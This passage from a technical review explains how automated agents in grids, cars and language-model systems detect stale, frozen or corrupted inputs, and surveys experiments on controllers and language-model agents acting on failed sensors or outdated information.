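A heartbeat helps an agent tell a quiet feed from a broken one. In quiet periods, Nasdaq's servers typically send an empty packet once a second, containing the next sequence number. If the receiver is waiting for message 1,006 and the heartbeat gives 1,007 as the next number, it has missed 1,006. If no heartbeat arrives, the source or the link has probably failed. The OPC Foundation's *6.10 Subscription Service Set* describes a "keep-alive" message that works the same way. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sends heartbeats on a derivatives feed every five seconds, so a lost price can go unnoticed there for longer.

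The receiver also needs a timeout, because heartbeats get lost. Suppose the source sends one heartbeat a second and the link loses 1% of them at random. A receiver that raises an alarm at the first missing heartbeat would raise about 864 false alarms a day. If it waits for three missing in a row, it raises a false alarm about once every 12 days, but it takes about three seconds to notice a dead link. A car that has 1.5 seconds to start braking would need a much faster heartbeat.

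A heartbeat proves only that the part sending it is working. A camera's driver program could send heartbeats on schedule while the image is frozen, so the heartbeat should come from the same step that takes the reading.

A missing heartbeat is also ambiguous when two machines monitor each other, since either the partner or the link between them may have failed. If each machine assumes the other has failed, both may take control, which engineers call "split-brain". PJM (2025), a grid operator in the eastern United States, discussed a communication failure between control centres in which an operator lost monitoring and control. Its lessons included using robust heartbeats and enough redundant machines to avoid split-brain.

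### Checks on the values

In January 2019, a frozen measurement in a German control system contributed to a long frequency deviation across Europe. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, lists in *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) the checks that its members on the continent adopted afterwards as best practice, although some were still adapting their systems. One check warns of a possible frozen reading if the measured flow on a cross-border line doesn't change by at least a set amount for, say, one minute, because flows on a busy line fluctuate all the time. A controller that sends commands every four seconds would use the frozen value about 15 times before the alarm. That delay would be too long for a car, but a grid can tolerate it.

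The set amount is hard to choose. If it is too large, a quiet line raises false alarms, and if it is too small, noise added after the fault can pass for real change. Some readings should also stay constant, such as the flow on an idle line. *Stale Data Detection*, an undated control-room guide, excludes zero readings for this reason, so its check misses any reading that freezes at zero. A frozen camera is easier to detect because sensor noise makes every live image slightly different, even when the car is parked. Two identical images in a row are strong evidence of a freeze, though a repeating loop of recorded images would pass this test.

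Range limits reject impossible values. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) gives the example of a negative voltage magnitude, which a grid operator can remove before any other analysis. Rate limits catch readings that change faster than is physically possible. For example, if a radar reports a car 30 metres ahead and then 10 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, the gap would have to be closing at 200 metres per second.

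Both limits catch gross errors but miss plausible ones. A frozen value passes both, and a meter that drifts slowly out of calibration can stay inside them for months. In markets they can also reject correct data, because a price that halves in a minute may be a typing error or a real crash. If the crash is real, an agent that discards the new price and keeps the old one would be trading on stale data because of its own safety check.

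Many systems also attach a quality label to each value. The OPC Foundation's standard has "good", "uncertain" and "bad", and it requires receivers to check the label before using the value. However, a server that doesn't support status information must label everything "good", so a "good" label can mean that nothing has checked the value.

### Comparing independent sources

A second measurement can expose a wrong value that looks plausible on its own. According to ENTSO-E's list, the first and second measurements of each cross-border flow should come from different sources over different communication paths. An alarm sounds if they differ by more than a set amount. Some systems use the average difference over a period, which prevents alarms when one source lags slightly behind the other. Operators also compare the totals for a whole border, check the live flow against a 15-minute average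 of metered values, and review the readings by hand once a day.

When two sources disagree, an agent can tell that something is wrong but not which source to believe. A third source can settle it if the three don't share a fault. For example, Coinbase's feed sends the same messages over two channels, which protects against network losses, but a wrong price from the exchange would appear on both.

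Physical laws can reveal a bad reading without an extra meter. Electricity can't build up inside a substation, so the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. Suppose 500 megawatts (MW) arrive on one line and leave as 300 and 200 on two others. The meter on the 300 MW line freezes, and the true flows then change to 520 in, and 340 and 180 out. The meters now show 520 MW in but only 480 MW out, so an operator investigates. If the substation loses its only link to the control room, however, all three readings freeze at 500, 300 and 200. They still balance for as long as the outage lasts, so this check can't detect the outage.

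Comparison is harder in cars because a camera, a lidar and a radar measure different things, and driving software often merges their data before comparing it. Possenti and colleagues observe that merging can hide a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. Merging can also fail to compensate for the fault. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated interference with one sensor at a time in five systems that combine camera and radar. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image severely degraded the systems' performance, even though the radar data was intact, because they relied mainly on the camera. The researchers recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking the sensors against each other.

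*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares redundant sensors in a test car, a Volkswagen ID.3, and triggers a fallback when they disagree.

### Comparing readings with a model

A grid control centre has thousands of readings that physics ties together. State estimation finds the voltages across the grid that best explain all the readings at once, and from these it calculates what every meter should have shown. The difference between a measured and an estimated value is called a residual. *PowerFDNet* (2022) gives the standard test for bad data, which adds up the squared residuals after dividing each by the variance of its meter's normal error:

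J = Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measured value, ẑᵢ is the estimated value and σᵢ² is the variance. If all the meters are working properly and their errors follow a bell curve, J follows a chi-square distribution. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts and on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of readings minus unknowns. A grid with n nodes has 2n − 1 unknowns, because each node has a voltage magnitude and an angle, and one angle serves as the reference.

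Suppose three readings give the flow on one line as 100, 102 and 110 MW, each with a standard error of 2 MW. The best estimate is the average, 104, and the residuals are −4, −2 and 6. J, the sum of the squared residuals divided by the variance, is (16 + 4 + 36)/4 = 14. Three readings and one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, so J would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time if the meters were healthy. Since 14 is above that threshold, the readings fail the test. To find the bad reading, operators commonly divide each residual by its own expected spread and remove the reading with the largest result, here 110. The other two readings then give a J of 0.5, well under the threshold.

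Now suppose the true flow is still 100, but the readings are 110, 111 and 112. The estimate is 111 and J is 0.5, so the test passes although every reading is about 10 MW too high. The test measures only disagreement, so errors that agree with one another pass it. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2022) credits a team led by Liu with the general result that an attacker can construct false readings that don't increase the residuals. Suppose the readings z depend linearly on the state x, so that z = Hx + error, where H is a matrix that describes the grid. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any change c in the state, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals the old one, z − Hx̂.

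A frozen region can have the same effect without an attacker. If all its readings stop updating at the same moment, they still describe a possible state of the grid, and the only readings that might conflict with them are those at the region's edge.

The test has two other gaps. It needs spare readings, because if only one meter measures the flow, the estimate equals the reading and the residual is always zero. In a large grid, a single moderate error may also add too little to the total to be detected. With 54 readings and 27 unknowns, J averages 27 when no readings are bad, and the 1% threshold is about 47. One reading that is wrong by four standard errors adds at most 16, so J usually stays below the threshold. Partly for this reason, operators on ENTSO-E's list also compare each reading with its own estimate, and can mark a suspicious one and exclude it from automatic control.

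Agents that track moving things can test each new reading against a forecast in the same way. In the earlier one-variable example with a growth factor of 1.2, the next forecast has an error variance of 2.4. A precise reading that differs from it by 5 scores 5²/2.4, or about 10, which is above the 1% threshold of 6.6. If three readings go missing first, the variance is 11.8 when the fourth arrives, and the same difference of 5 scores only 2.1. The test is therefore weakest after an outage, when the agent most needs to know whether the data is good again.

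### The clock-deviation alarm

European operators added an alarm that works without finding the faulty meter. A wrong flow reading in any country's automatic control makes its generators produce too much or too little, which moves the frequency of the whole interconnected grid away from 50 hertz (Hz). ENTSO-E estimates that a 600 MW error shifts the frequency by about 20 millihertz (mHz), which is too little to trigger the older 50 mHz alarm. But a small shortfall adds up over time. Some electric clocks count 50 grid oscillations as one second, so they fall behind when the frequency is low.

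A shortfall of 30 mHz is 0.06% of the normal 50 Hz, so the clocks lose about 8.6 seconds over 4 hours. The alarm sounds when the deviation changes by more than 6 seconds within 4 hours, which corresponds to an average frequency error of about 21 mHz. The 30 mHz shortfall would trigger it after roughly 2 hours and 50 minutes.

Two coordination centres calculate the deviation independently. Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, compares the grid's current clock time with its value four hours earlier, while Amprion, a German operator, adds up the frequency deviations over the same period. After an alarm, the two centres call each other to confirm that the deviation is real, then look for its source. If they can't find the source, they contact every operator.

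The alarm doesn't show what caused an error or in which country, and smaller errors don't trigger it. An error of 400 MW shifts the frequency by about 13 mHz and the clocks by under 4 seconds in 4 hours. Operators have a second alarm for a total deviation of 60 seconds, but a steady 13 mHz shift would take about two and a half days to trigger it.

### Perception systems that judge their own inputs

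The checks on a grid reading don't transfer easily to a camera image, which has millions of values and no simple valid range. Developers of learned systems have tried several ways to get them to detect when their input, or their interpretation of it, is unreliable.

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input differs from a model's training data. It can flag heavy fog if the training data had none, but it tends to miss a frozen or late image, which usually looks like any other image. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* treats such detection as only one part of monitoring, which must also cover the sensor data, the data flow and the model's delays.

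Unfamiliar data can also be accurate. *Connected Dependability Cage* tested a camera-based anomaly monitor with a person lying in the road ahead of the car, which the paper treated as unknown behaviour by a known kind of object. The camera was working, and an agent that discarded the image as abnormal would have discarded the most important information in it. An alarm from such a monitor is therefore a better reason to slow down than to stop using the sensor.

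The most obvious estimate of uncertainty, the model's own confidence, can do worse than guessing at detecting missed objects. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested ways to flag moments when a lidar-based detector had missed a road user in a 50-metre-long corridor ahead of the car. They measured the chance that a monitor gives a bad frame a higher warning score than a good one, where guessing would score 50%. Warnings based on the detector's low confidence scored 44%, probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, so the detector is very confident about something else in the scene.

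The monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues summarizes the signals inside the detector's early layers with statistics such as the mean and the maximum, then feeds four successive summaries, covering 1.5 seconds, into a small neural network. It scored 70%, compared with 69% for a version that saw one frame at a time. When set to catch 95% of the bad frames, it also flagged 76% of the good ones. Since about 15% of the test frames were bad, fewer than one in five of those flags would have been correct. Even when set to catch only half the bad frames, it flagged 24% of the good ones. They therefore present it as a low-compute supplement to other evidence, not as a standalone alarm.

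A language-based signal did better in mild conditions. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a driving model that writes out its reasoning, using an alarm that went off whenever added image noise changed that text. With mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of the cases in which the planned path shifted by more than 5 metres, with false alarms in 4.1% of the others. With severe noise, it caught 63.3%, and false alarms rose to 27.1%, because the model kept writing coherent explanations that no longer matched its driving. The method also needs a clean copy of each noisy image for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have.

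Another approach is to track how accurate the system's forecasts are. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) compares the predicted paths of other road users with the paths they then take, and checks for a lasting increase in the error. The method works with any predictor and needs no access to its internals. However, the comparison has to wait until the road users have moved, and it relies on the car's own sensors for their actual paths, so those paths will also be wrong if the sensors freeze.

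Detecting a dirty or blocked sensor is a narrower task, but it is still unsettled. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) compares two ways of locating dirt on a car's camera, labeling tiles of the image and labeling individual pixels. It notes that human annotators disagree about how badly an image is obscured, which makes precise grades of soiling hard to learn or test. For lidar, *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* (2026) says that researchers have not yet studied blockage widely.

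Tesla's driver-assistance system relies only on cameras and has software to detect when their view degrades. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from an investigation by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, identified nine crashes on public roads, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The crashes can't show how often the detection works, since nobody reports when a warning came in time.

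NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognize at all. Those times, plus the driver's reaction time, have to fit before the switching deadline.

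### Thresholds and false alarms

A check that is nearly always right can still raise many false alarms if it runs often. A check that runs every second runs 86,400 times a day. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs, that is about nine a day, and ten such checks on different inputs would raise nearly ninety. A car that runs one such check ten times a second would raise false alarms at the same rate as those ten checks.

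If the input fails once a month and the check always catches it, there are about 260 false alarms for each real one, so a single alarm means a 0.4% chance that the input is bad. Under the earlier rule, an agent that loses 99 times as much from bad data as from a needless fallback should fall back when that chance exceeds 1%. A single alarm therefore isn't enough reason for it to fall back, even though the check is 99.99% accurate.

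A persistence rule requires the check to fail several times in a row. Errors tend to last, because glare that confuses a camera now will probably still be there a second later. If errors were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 30,000 years. But if each false alarm has an even chance of continuing for another second, about a quarter of the nine daily false alarms will last for three checks, which leaves about two a day. That is 65 false alarms a month for each real failure, so an alarm now means a 1.5% chance of bad data, and the agent should fall back. The rule delays the agent's reaction by two more seconds.

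European grid operators wait less time before raising a warning when the problem is larger. The warning light for the continental grid turns yellow when the frequency is more than 50 mHz off for 15 minutes, or more than 100 mHz off for 5 minutes. It turns red when the frequency is more than 200 mHz off for 30 seconds.

A cumulative sum does something similar without fixed steps. Suppose a car's forecasts are normally off by 0.5 metres, but by 1.5 metres when a sensor degrades. At each step, the program subtracts 1 metre from the latest error and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 3 metres. A single error of 3 metres lifts the total to 2, and normal errors then bring it back to zero. If the sensor degrades, the total grows by half a metre per step and reaches 3 in six steps. An alarm level of 5 would give fewer false alarms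 but take ten steps. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes this trade-off using the average time between false alarms and the worst-case average delay in detecting a real change. A designer can choose the delay that the switching deadline allows and accept the resulting false alarms.

The agent also needs a rule for leaving the fallback. If it uses the same threshold for entering and leaving, it can switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose a car stops using its camera when images are more than 150 milliseconds old, and successive images are 140, 160, 145 and 155 milliseconds old. With one threshold, the car stops or resumes using the camera at every image after the first. If it resumes only when images are less than 100 milliseconds old, it stops using the camera at the second image and does not resume during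 this sequence.

An agent should usually require more evidence to resume normal operation than to leave it, because the first data after an outage is often the worst. When a link recovers, queued messages may arrive in a burst, in the right order and with nothing missing, so the sequence numbers and heartbeats will look healthy. Only the source timestamps show that the data is old. The agent should therefore wait for a run of readings that are fresh by the source's clock before resuming.

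## Experiments with driving and grid controllers whose sensors fail

No check catches every bad input, so a controller will sometimes act on one. Researchers have tested how learned controllers respond by removing, delaying or corrupting their inputs. Nearly all of these tests use recorded data or simulation, and most of the driving tests measure how well the software detects objects, not how the car drives.

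### When a car loses its lidar or its cameras

Many driverless cars merge camera images and lidar scans into one overhead map of their surroundings, called a bird's-eye view, and detect objects on that map. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested systems of this kind on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. They scored detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding real objects without reporting false ones. BEVFusion, a standard system, scored 66.9 with both sensors working and 56.2 with every camera blacked out. With the lidar blacked out it scored zero, even though the cameras still worked. The researchers attribute this to the software having learned to rely on the lidar, and to the empty lidar data spoiling the merged map.

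Their alternative, Grace-BEV, makes two bird's-eye versions of the camera images. One uses lidar to place the image content at the right distance, and the other estimates distance from the images alone. A small network called the router calculates a weight α, between 0 and 1, from the average and peak signals in the processed lidar data. The system then mixes the two versions:

camera map = α × lidar-guided version + (1 − α) × camera-only version

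Another component rescales the mixed camera map and the lidar map point by point before merging them, so it can reduce the influence of parts that are empty or corrupted.

The researchers trained the camera-only path first, then froze it while they trained the router and the merging component, and finally trained everything together. In the last two stages, a quarter of the examples had no lidar and another quarter had no camera images. Modality dropout, also called sensor dropout, is the usual way to train with random sensor loss. The table gives the scores for one version of BEVFusion.

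| Input | Ordinary BEVFusion | BEVFusion with sensor dropout only | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| Lidar missing | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Lidar covers only 120° | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 |
| All cameras missing | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |

Training with sensor dropout alone lowered the score by about 11 points when the sensors were healthy, and recovered little of the lost performance when the lidar failed. Dropout also protects only against the sensor failures included in training. Leaving the no-lidar examples out of Grace-BEV's training cut its score without lidar from 32.8 to 5.2.

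Grace-BEV without lidar still scores less than half of what it scores with both sensors. A camera-only detector scored 32.6, so a car with Grace-BEV and a failed lidar detects objects about as well as a car that never had a lidar. That is much better than zero, but it hardly justifies driving at the same speed. MEFormer, which has about twice as many parameters, did better in the same comparison, scoring 41.0 without lidar and 70.5 with both sensors.

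The router's average weight falls only from 0.81 with healthy sensors to about 0.49 with no lidar, so about half the mixture still comes from the version that needs lidar. That weight is hard to reconcile with the paper's scores. The router's only input is lidar data, which should be the same in every frame when the lidar is dead, so the weight should stay constant at about 0.49. Yet when the researchers fixed the weight at 0.5, the score without lidar was 24.1, well below the router's 32.8. Zhang and colleagues caution that the weight is tuned for detection and is not a calibrated estimate of whether the lidar is reliable.

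### Late and corrupted sensors

Zhang and colleagues also delayed either the camera or the lidar by one, two or three frames. Grace-BEV outperformed ordinary BEVFusion at every delay, even though it was trained with dropped sensors but never with delayed ones. The length of the delays is unclear because the paper gives them in frames. The lidar in nuScenes scans twenty times a second, but the labelled frames are half a second apart, so three frames could mean 0.15 seconds or 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the misalignment would be 3 metres or 30 metres. The tests at Zoox are easier to apply to a real car because they used a delay of exactly 100 milliseconds.

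Corruption is harder to simulate than loss because a corrupted sensor still sends data. In simulated snow at the highest of five severities, Grace-BEV scored 2.5 and ordinary BEVFusion scored 0.5, so neither was usable. In the thickest fog, Grace-BEV scored 55.4 and BEVFusion scored 50.0.

Systems that combine camera and radar, by contrast, rely mainly on the camera, which is why moderate camera faults did them such damage in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Three kinds of radar corruption did much less harm in the same tests, especially to object detection. That isn't evidence of robustness, because systems that filter their radar points heavily and rely on the camera lose little when the radar fails but also get little help from a healthy radar when the camera fails. Zhou and colleagues never corrupted both sensors at once, as heavy rain or spray might.

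To handle bad weather, *RAF* (2026) predicts how reliable each pixel of the camera image is and suppresses the unreliable ones before merging the image with lidar and radar data. It scored up to 7.4 points higher than a system that used only lidar and radar, so a partly spoiled image was still useful. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) instead adds small modules that clean up the data from a corrupted sensor and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged, which would suit a company that doesn't want to retrain and recheck the whole system.

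A common weakness of this research is that the faults are known in advance. According to *SARFusion* (2026), many methods focus on predefined corruptions or the loss of a whole sensor. A fairer test is to train only on clean data and then corrupt the inputs, as *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) does.

### From detection scores to driving

A detection score counts every object equally, so a parked car 40 metres to the side matters as much as a child in the lane. It also comes from recorded drives, in which missing an object doesn't change where the car goes next. To find out whether a car would crash, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions change what it senses next.

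*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a racing simulator and intermittently blocked two sensors, one for engine speed and one for the car's position across the track. With a 50% chance of blocking, a neural-network driver crashed after 21 metres on one track and 71 metres on another, while a readable program generated to do the same job covered 1,976 and 1,477 metres. With a 90% chance, the network covered 17 and 20 metres and the program 200 and 287. The researchers chose those two sensors because the program depended on them, so the test did not favour it. The result comes from one small simulated task and an old network, but it fits Sha's case for keeping a simple controller in reserve.

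*Perception Simplex* (2022) tested a safety layer for a full driving system in simulation. A car approached another vehicle in its path at between 5 and 40 metres per second, while a fault prevented the learned detector from reporting that vehicle. The researchers counted collisions and safe stops separately. But the lidar kept working, so the test covers a detector that misses objects, not a sensor that stops sending data or sends it late.

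Closed-loop tests that remove a sensor from a modern driving system seem to be rare, and the usual scoring would make their results hard to interpret. The standard driving score in CARLA, a widely used simulator, multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty factor for infractions. If a car loses its cameras halfway along a route and stops safely, it scores 0.5. If it instead drives on, hits another car (a penalty factor of 0.6) and reaches the end, it scores 0.6. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) criticizes scores of this type in a related setting, where a car faces a gap that is too narrow. A measure based on reaching the goal doesn't distinguish a correct stop in front of the gap from a failure.

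### When and where to stop

If the car stops, it has to choose when to begin braking and where to end up. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) reports that Lee, Jeong and colleagues showed in 2024 that both choices affect safety after a fault. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) set up a simulation of the main alternatives, in which one car in a line of automated vehicles detects a fault and has to park on the hard shoulder. The car either starts braking in its lane or leaves the lane before braking, which interferes less with the cars behind.

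Stale data limits how a car can stop. The car described earlier travels at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop and last saw 70 metres of clear road. Moving to the shoulder at full speed for 3 seconds and then stopping would take 100 metres, so the car has to stop in its lane. That is dangerous if a driver 20 metres behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, because the driver covers 30 metres before braking. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would give the driver more time, but it also takes 100 metres. A car that has lost its view of the road ahead is therefore the least able to stop without endangering the driver behind, while a car with a fault elsewhere, such as in one of two steering motors, can use its cameras to reach the shoulder.

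In Ferreira and Fallahi's model, a car failed the safety check if it had to keep driving after certain sensor failures, but the same car passed if it only had to stop. The choice of fallback therefore determines which sensors need a backup. The model's inputs are invented numbers, so it demonstrates a method and doesn't describe any real car.

Later work questions whether stopping should count as success. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings hasn't performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up somewhere safe. By that standard, the blind stop that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors is a last resort. *Automated vehicles* (2026) examines the risks after the car has stopped. On the hard shoulder, a remote operator can leave it for a while, since the risk is only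 slightly above the accepted level. In a traffic lane, the operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. A simulation that ends when the car stops leaves out these later risks.

### Learned controllers on power grids

There seem to be few tests that delay or remove a learned grid controller's measurements, and most robustness tests add noise instead. The clearest recent test of delay concerns oscillations, in which generators in distant regions can swing against each other and send power back and forth every second or two. A damping controller uses measurements from across the grid to counteract these swings.

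Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on a simulated 68-node grid. Their training method improves the average result while limiting how much results vary. They gave each communication link a different delay of up to 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller kept the frequency steadier than two controllers that took the usual approach of estimating the delay and correcting for it, with estimates off by up to 15% and 30%. Over 100 scenarios, limiting the variation made average performance slightly worse and the worst cases much better, which is a sensible trade for a grid.

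The researchers also dropped between 2.5% and 10% of the measurements, each independently of the others, and the controller reused the last value it had. Frequency deviations grew with the loss rate, but the controller trained with the limit still performed better than one trained without it. If the controller acts every hundredth of a second, as such controllers typically do, the chance of losing five readings in a row at a 10% loss rate is 1 in 100,000. The test would therefore have contained almost no gaps longer than 0.05 seconds, so it doesn't show how the controller would handle an outage of a full second. The controller is also simpler than a neural network, since it is a fixed linear formula tuned by reinforcement learning.

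For comparison, *Hyperscale Data Centers as Wide-Area Damping Actuators for Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2026) simulated a conventional controller that damps a swing by varying the power a data centre uses. Without control, each swing in the test grid was about 19% smaller than the one before, and with control about 31% smaller. The benefit had disappeared when the measurements were 443 milliseconds late. The swing repeats about every two seconds, so a correction delayed that long is nearly a quarter of a cycle behind and no longer opposes the motion. A controller that used only the frequency at its own site damped the swing equally well but had to move about twice as much power. Because it needs no distant data, it is a natural fallback for when the link fails.

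In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a learned agent that reroutes power around overloaded lines on a simulated 14-node grid. At each five-minute step, there was a 20% chance that another reading would go wrong, for half an hour on average. A fifth of these faults set the reading to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. The agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with clean data. However, it took noticeably more actions, and when a fault changed its decision, the new action had almost nothing in common with the original.

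Tests with random faults underestimate the harm bad data can do. Tjhay and colleagues also trained a second program to choose which readings to alter and when. When it interfered, the agent's survival time, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal levels. This was a simulated attack, but an unlucky combination of ordinary faults could resemble one. The random test rarely produced such combinations, because even at the 20% fault rate an average of only about 1.2 readings were wrong at any moment.

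*A Graph Policy Network Approach for Volt-Var Control in Power Distribution Systems* (2021) tested a larger loss of data. It trained two neural networks to regulate voltage and then set some of the voltage readings to zero. With 75% of the readings missing on a 123-node grid, the reward of an ordinary network fell by 272%. The reward is a sum of penalties, so the penalties nearly quadrupled. The other network had the same connections as the grid, so it could use readings from neighbouring nodes to fill the gaps, and its reward fell by only 12%. It was slower to train on the largest grid, with 8,500 nodes, but its reward fell by 5% there, compared with 86% for the ordinary network.

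Sensor noise seems to matter less than errors in the grid model used for training. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, built a controller that reduces solar output, car charging and heat-pump use when a local network is overloaded, using readings from only a tenth of the connection points. In simulation, it removed 98.9% of the total violation of the network's limits with exact readings and 98.8% with realistic noise. When they trained it on a model whose line properties were typically wrong by 5%, it removed 79.6% and failed to clear 301 of 726 overloaded cases, compared with 60 with an accurate model. They leave communication delays to future work.

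Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on groups of learned controllers, some of which regulated grid voltage. Controllers that coped with one kind of disturbance often failed under another, so good performance with noisy readings is weak evidence that a controller can handle missing ones. They didn't test late or missing data.

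Delay alone can greatly reduce a learned controller's performance. In *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025), a standard learning algorithm lost 35 to 45% of its reward under fixed delays and 80% under random delays taken from measurements on 5G equipment. Engineers can use control theory to calculate how much delay a linear controller tolerates, but *CALF* (2026) points out that no similar guarantee exists for deep neural networks. The evidence for those networks comes mostly from testing, so the choice of which faults to inject matters a great deal.

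### Faults that nobody notices

Most of the faults in these experiments are easy to recognize. A dead lidar returns no points, and a voltage reading of zero is impossible on a working grid, so a heartbeat or range check would catch either immediately. The 2021 voltage test therefore shows how a network behaves without such a check. A frozen value can pass both checks, but none of these experiments froze a plausible reading for minutes while the real value changed.

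Graceful degradation can make a sensor fault even harder to detect. When ordinary BEVFusion loses its lidar, it detects nothing, and even a crude monitor would notice a complete lack of objects in the middle of a city. Grace-BEV still produces a believable list of objects, but many are missing. A monitor can't simply infer the fault from the router's weight either, because the weights for clean and badly corrupted frames overlap substantially. Similarly, an operator who judged Tjhay and colleagues' agent by whether it kept the power on would see almost no difference at the 20% fault rate, but the agent's extra actions were a better warning sign.

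Smooth degradation is still much better than collapse, since a car that detects nothing can't choose a safe place to stop. The danger is that the car continues as normal because its software still partly works. Designers can reduce this risk by monitoring each sensor separately from the merged result and limiting the car's speed according to which sensors still work. Grace-BEV would then be useful mainly in the seconds the car takes to slow down and stop.

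## Experiments with language-model agents acting on outdated information

An agent built around a language model works from a block of text called its context, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier lookups. The model reads the context and writes either an answer or a tool call, a request in a set format such as "get the status of job 12". The surrounding software, called the runtime, carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each result stays in the context unchanged, so it can do the same damage as a frozen value. For example, the context still lists a job as "failed" after someone has restarted it.

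Minutes or hours can pass between an agent reading data and acting on it, because the agent may reason at length, call other tools or wait for a person to approve its plan. Meanwhile, other people and programs may change the data. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, a decades-old problem in conventional software in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old check. The experiments on language-model agents mostly use simulations, test databases or scripted conversations.

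### Elapsed time

A language model cannot measure time and can only infer from its context how long something took, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko explain in *AgentTime* (2026). They asked three leading systems how long each had taken over 23 tasks it had just finished. With the clues in an ordinary transcript, such as dates in log files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. Without them, it was typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the OpenAI models' error came from short exam-style questions, and on the other tasks they were wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. All three systems were almost exact when they had a tool that reported the elapsed time.

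A clock helps only if the agent checks it. In one run, the researchers asked Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the time, and answered after 15 minutes. If the task had been to trade on a price it read at the start, that price would have been 15 minutes old when it acted.

Agents also have to judge whether information is too old to rely on. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a dataset called TicToc. Its 76 scenarios range from stock markets, where facts change within seconds, to archives, where they hardly change. In each of its 1,864 dialogues, the agent looks something up, and the user later asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it still held. Each dialogue has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least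 five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

The score is the average of two success rates, one for cases where people wanted a new lookup and one for cases where they wanted a direct answer. A model that always does a new lookup gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, and stating the length of the gap helped little more than the timestamps did.

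With timestamps, most models made more lookups of both kinds but didn't get much better at telling the cases apart. They also made more lookups in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of messages to estimate age. That would work badly, because twenty quick messages may take two minutes, while a price from two messages ago may be a day old. Alibaba's Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts.

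A general reminder that time passes had little or no effect. Examples showing when to check again helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, considerably, but did little for most others. Training worked much better. Small open models trained on some of the scenarios improved greatly on the rest, so the weakness seems to come at least partly from what the models were trained on. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the score measures agreement with human preferences, not the harm from stale answers. *ChronoState* (2026) instead relies on the software, describing a model that receives the elapsed time as a trusted system variable, outside the visible text.

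### Continuing with an outdated plan

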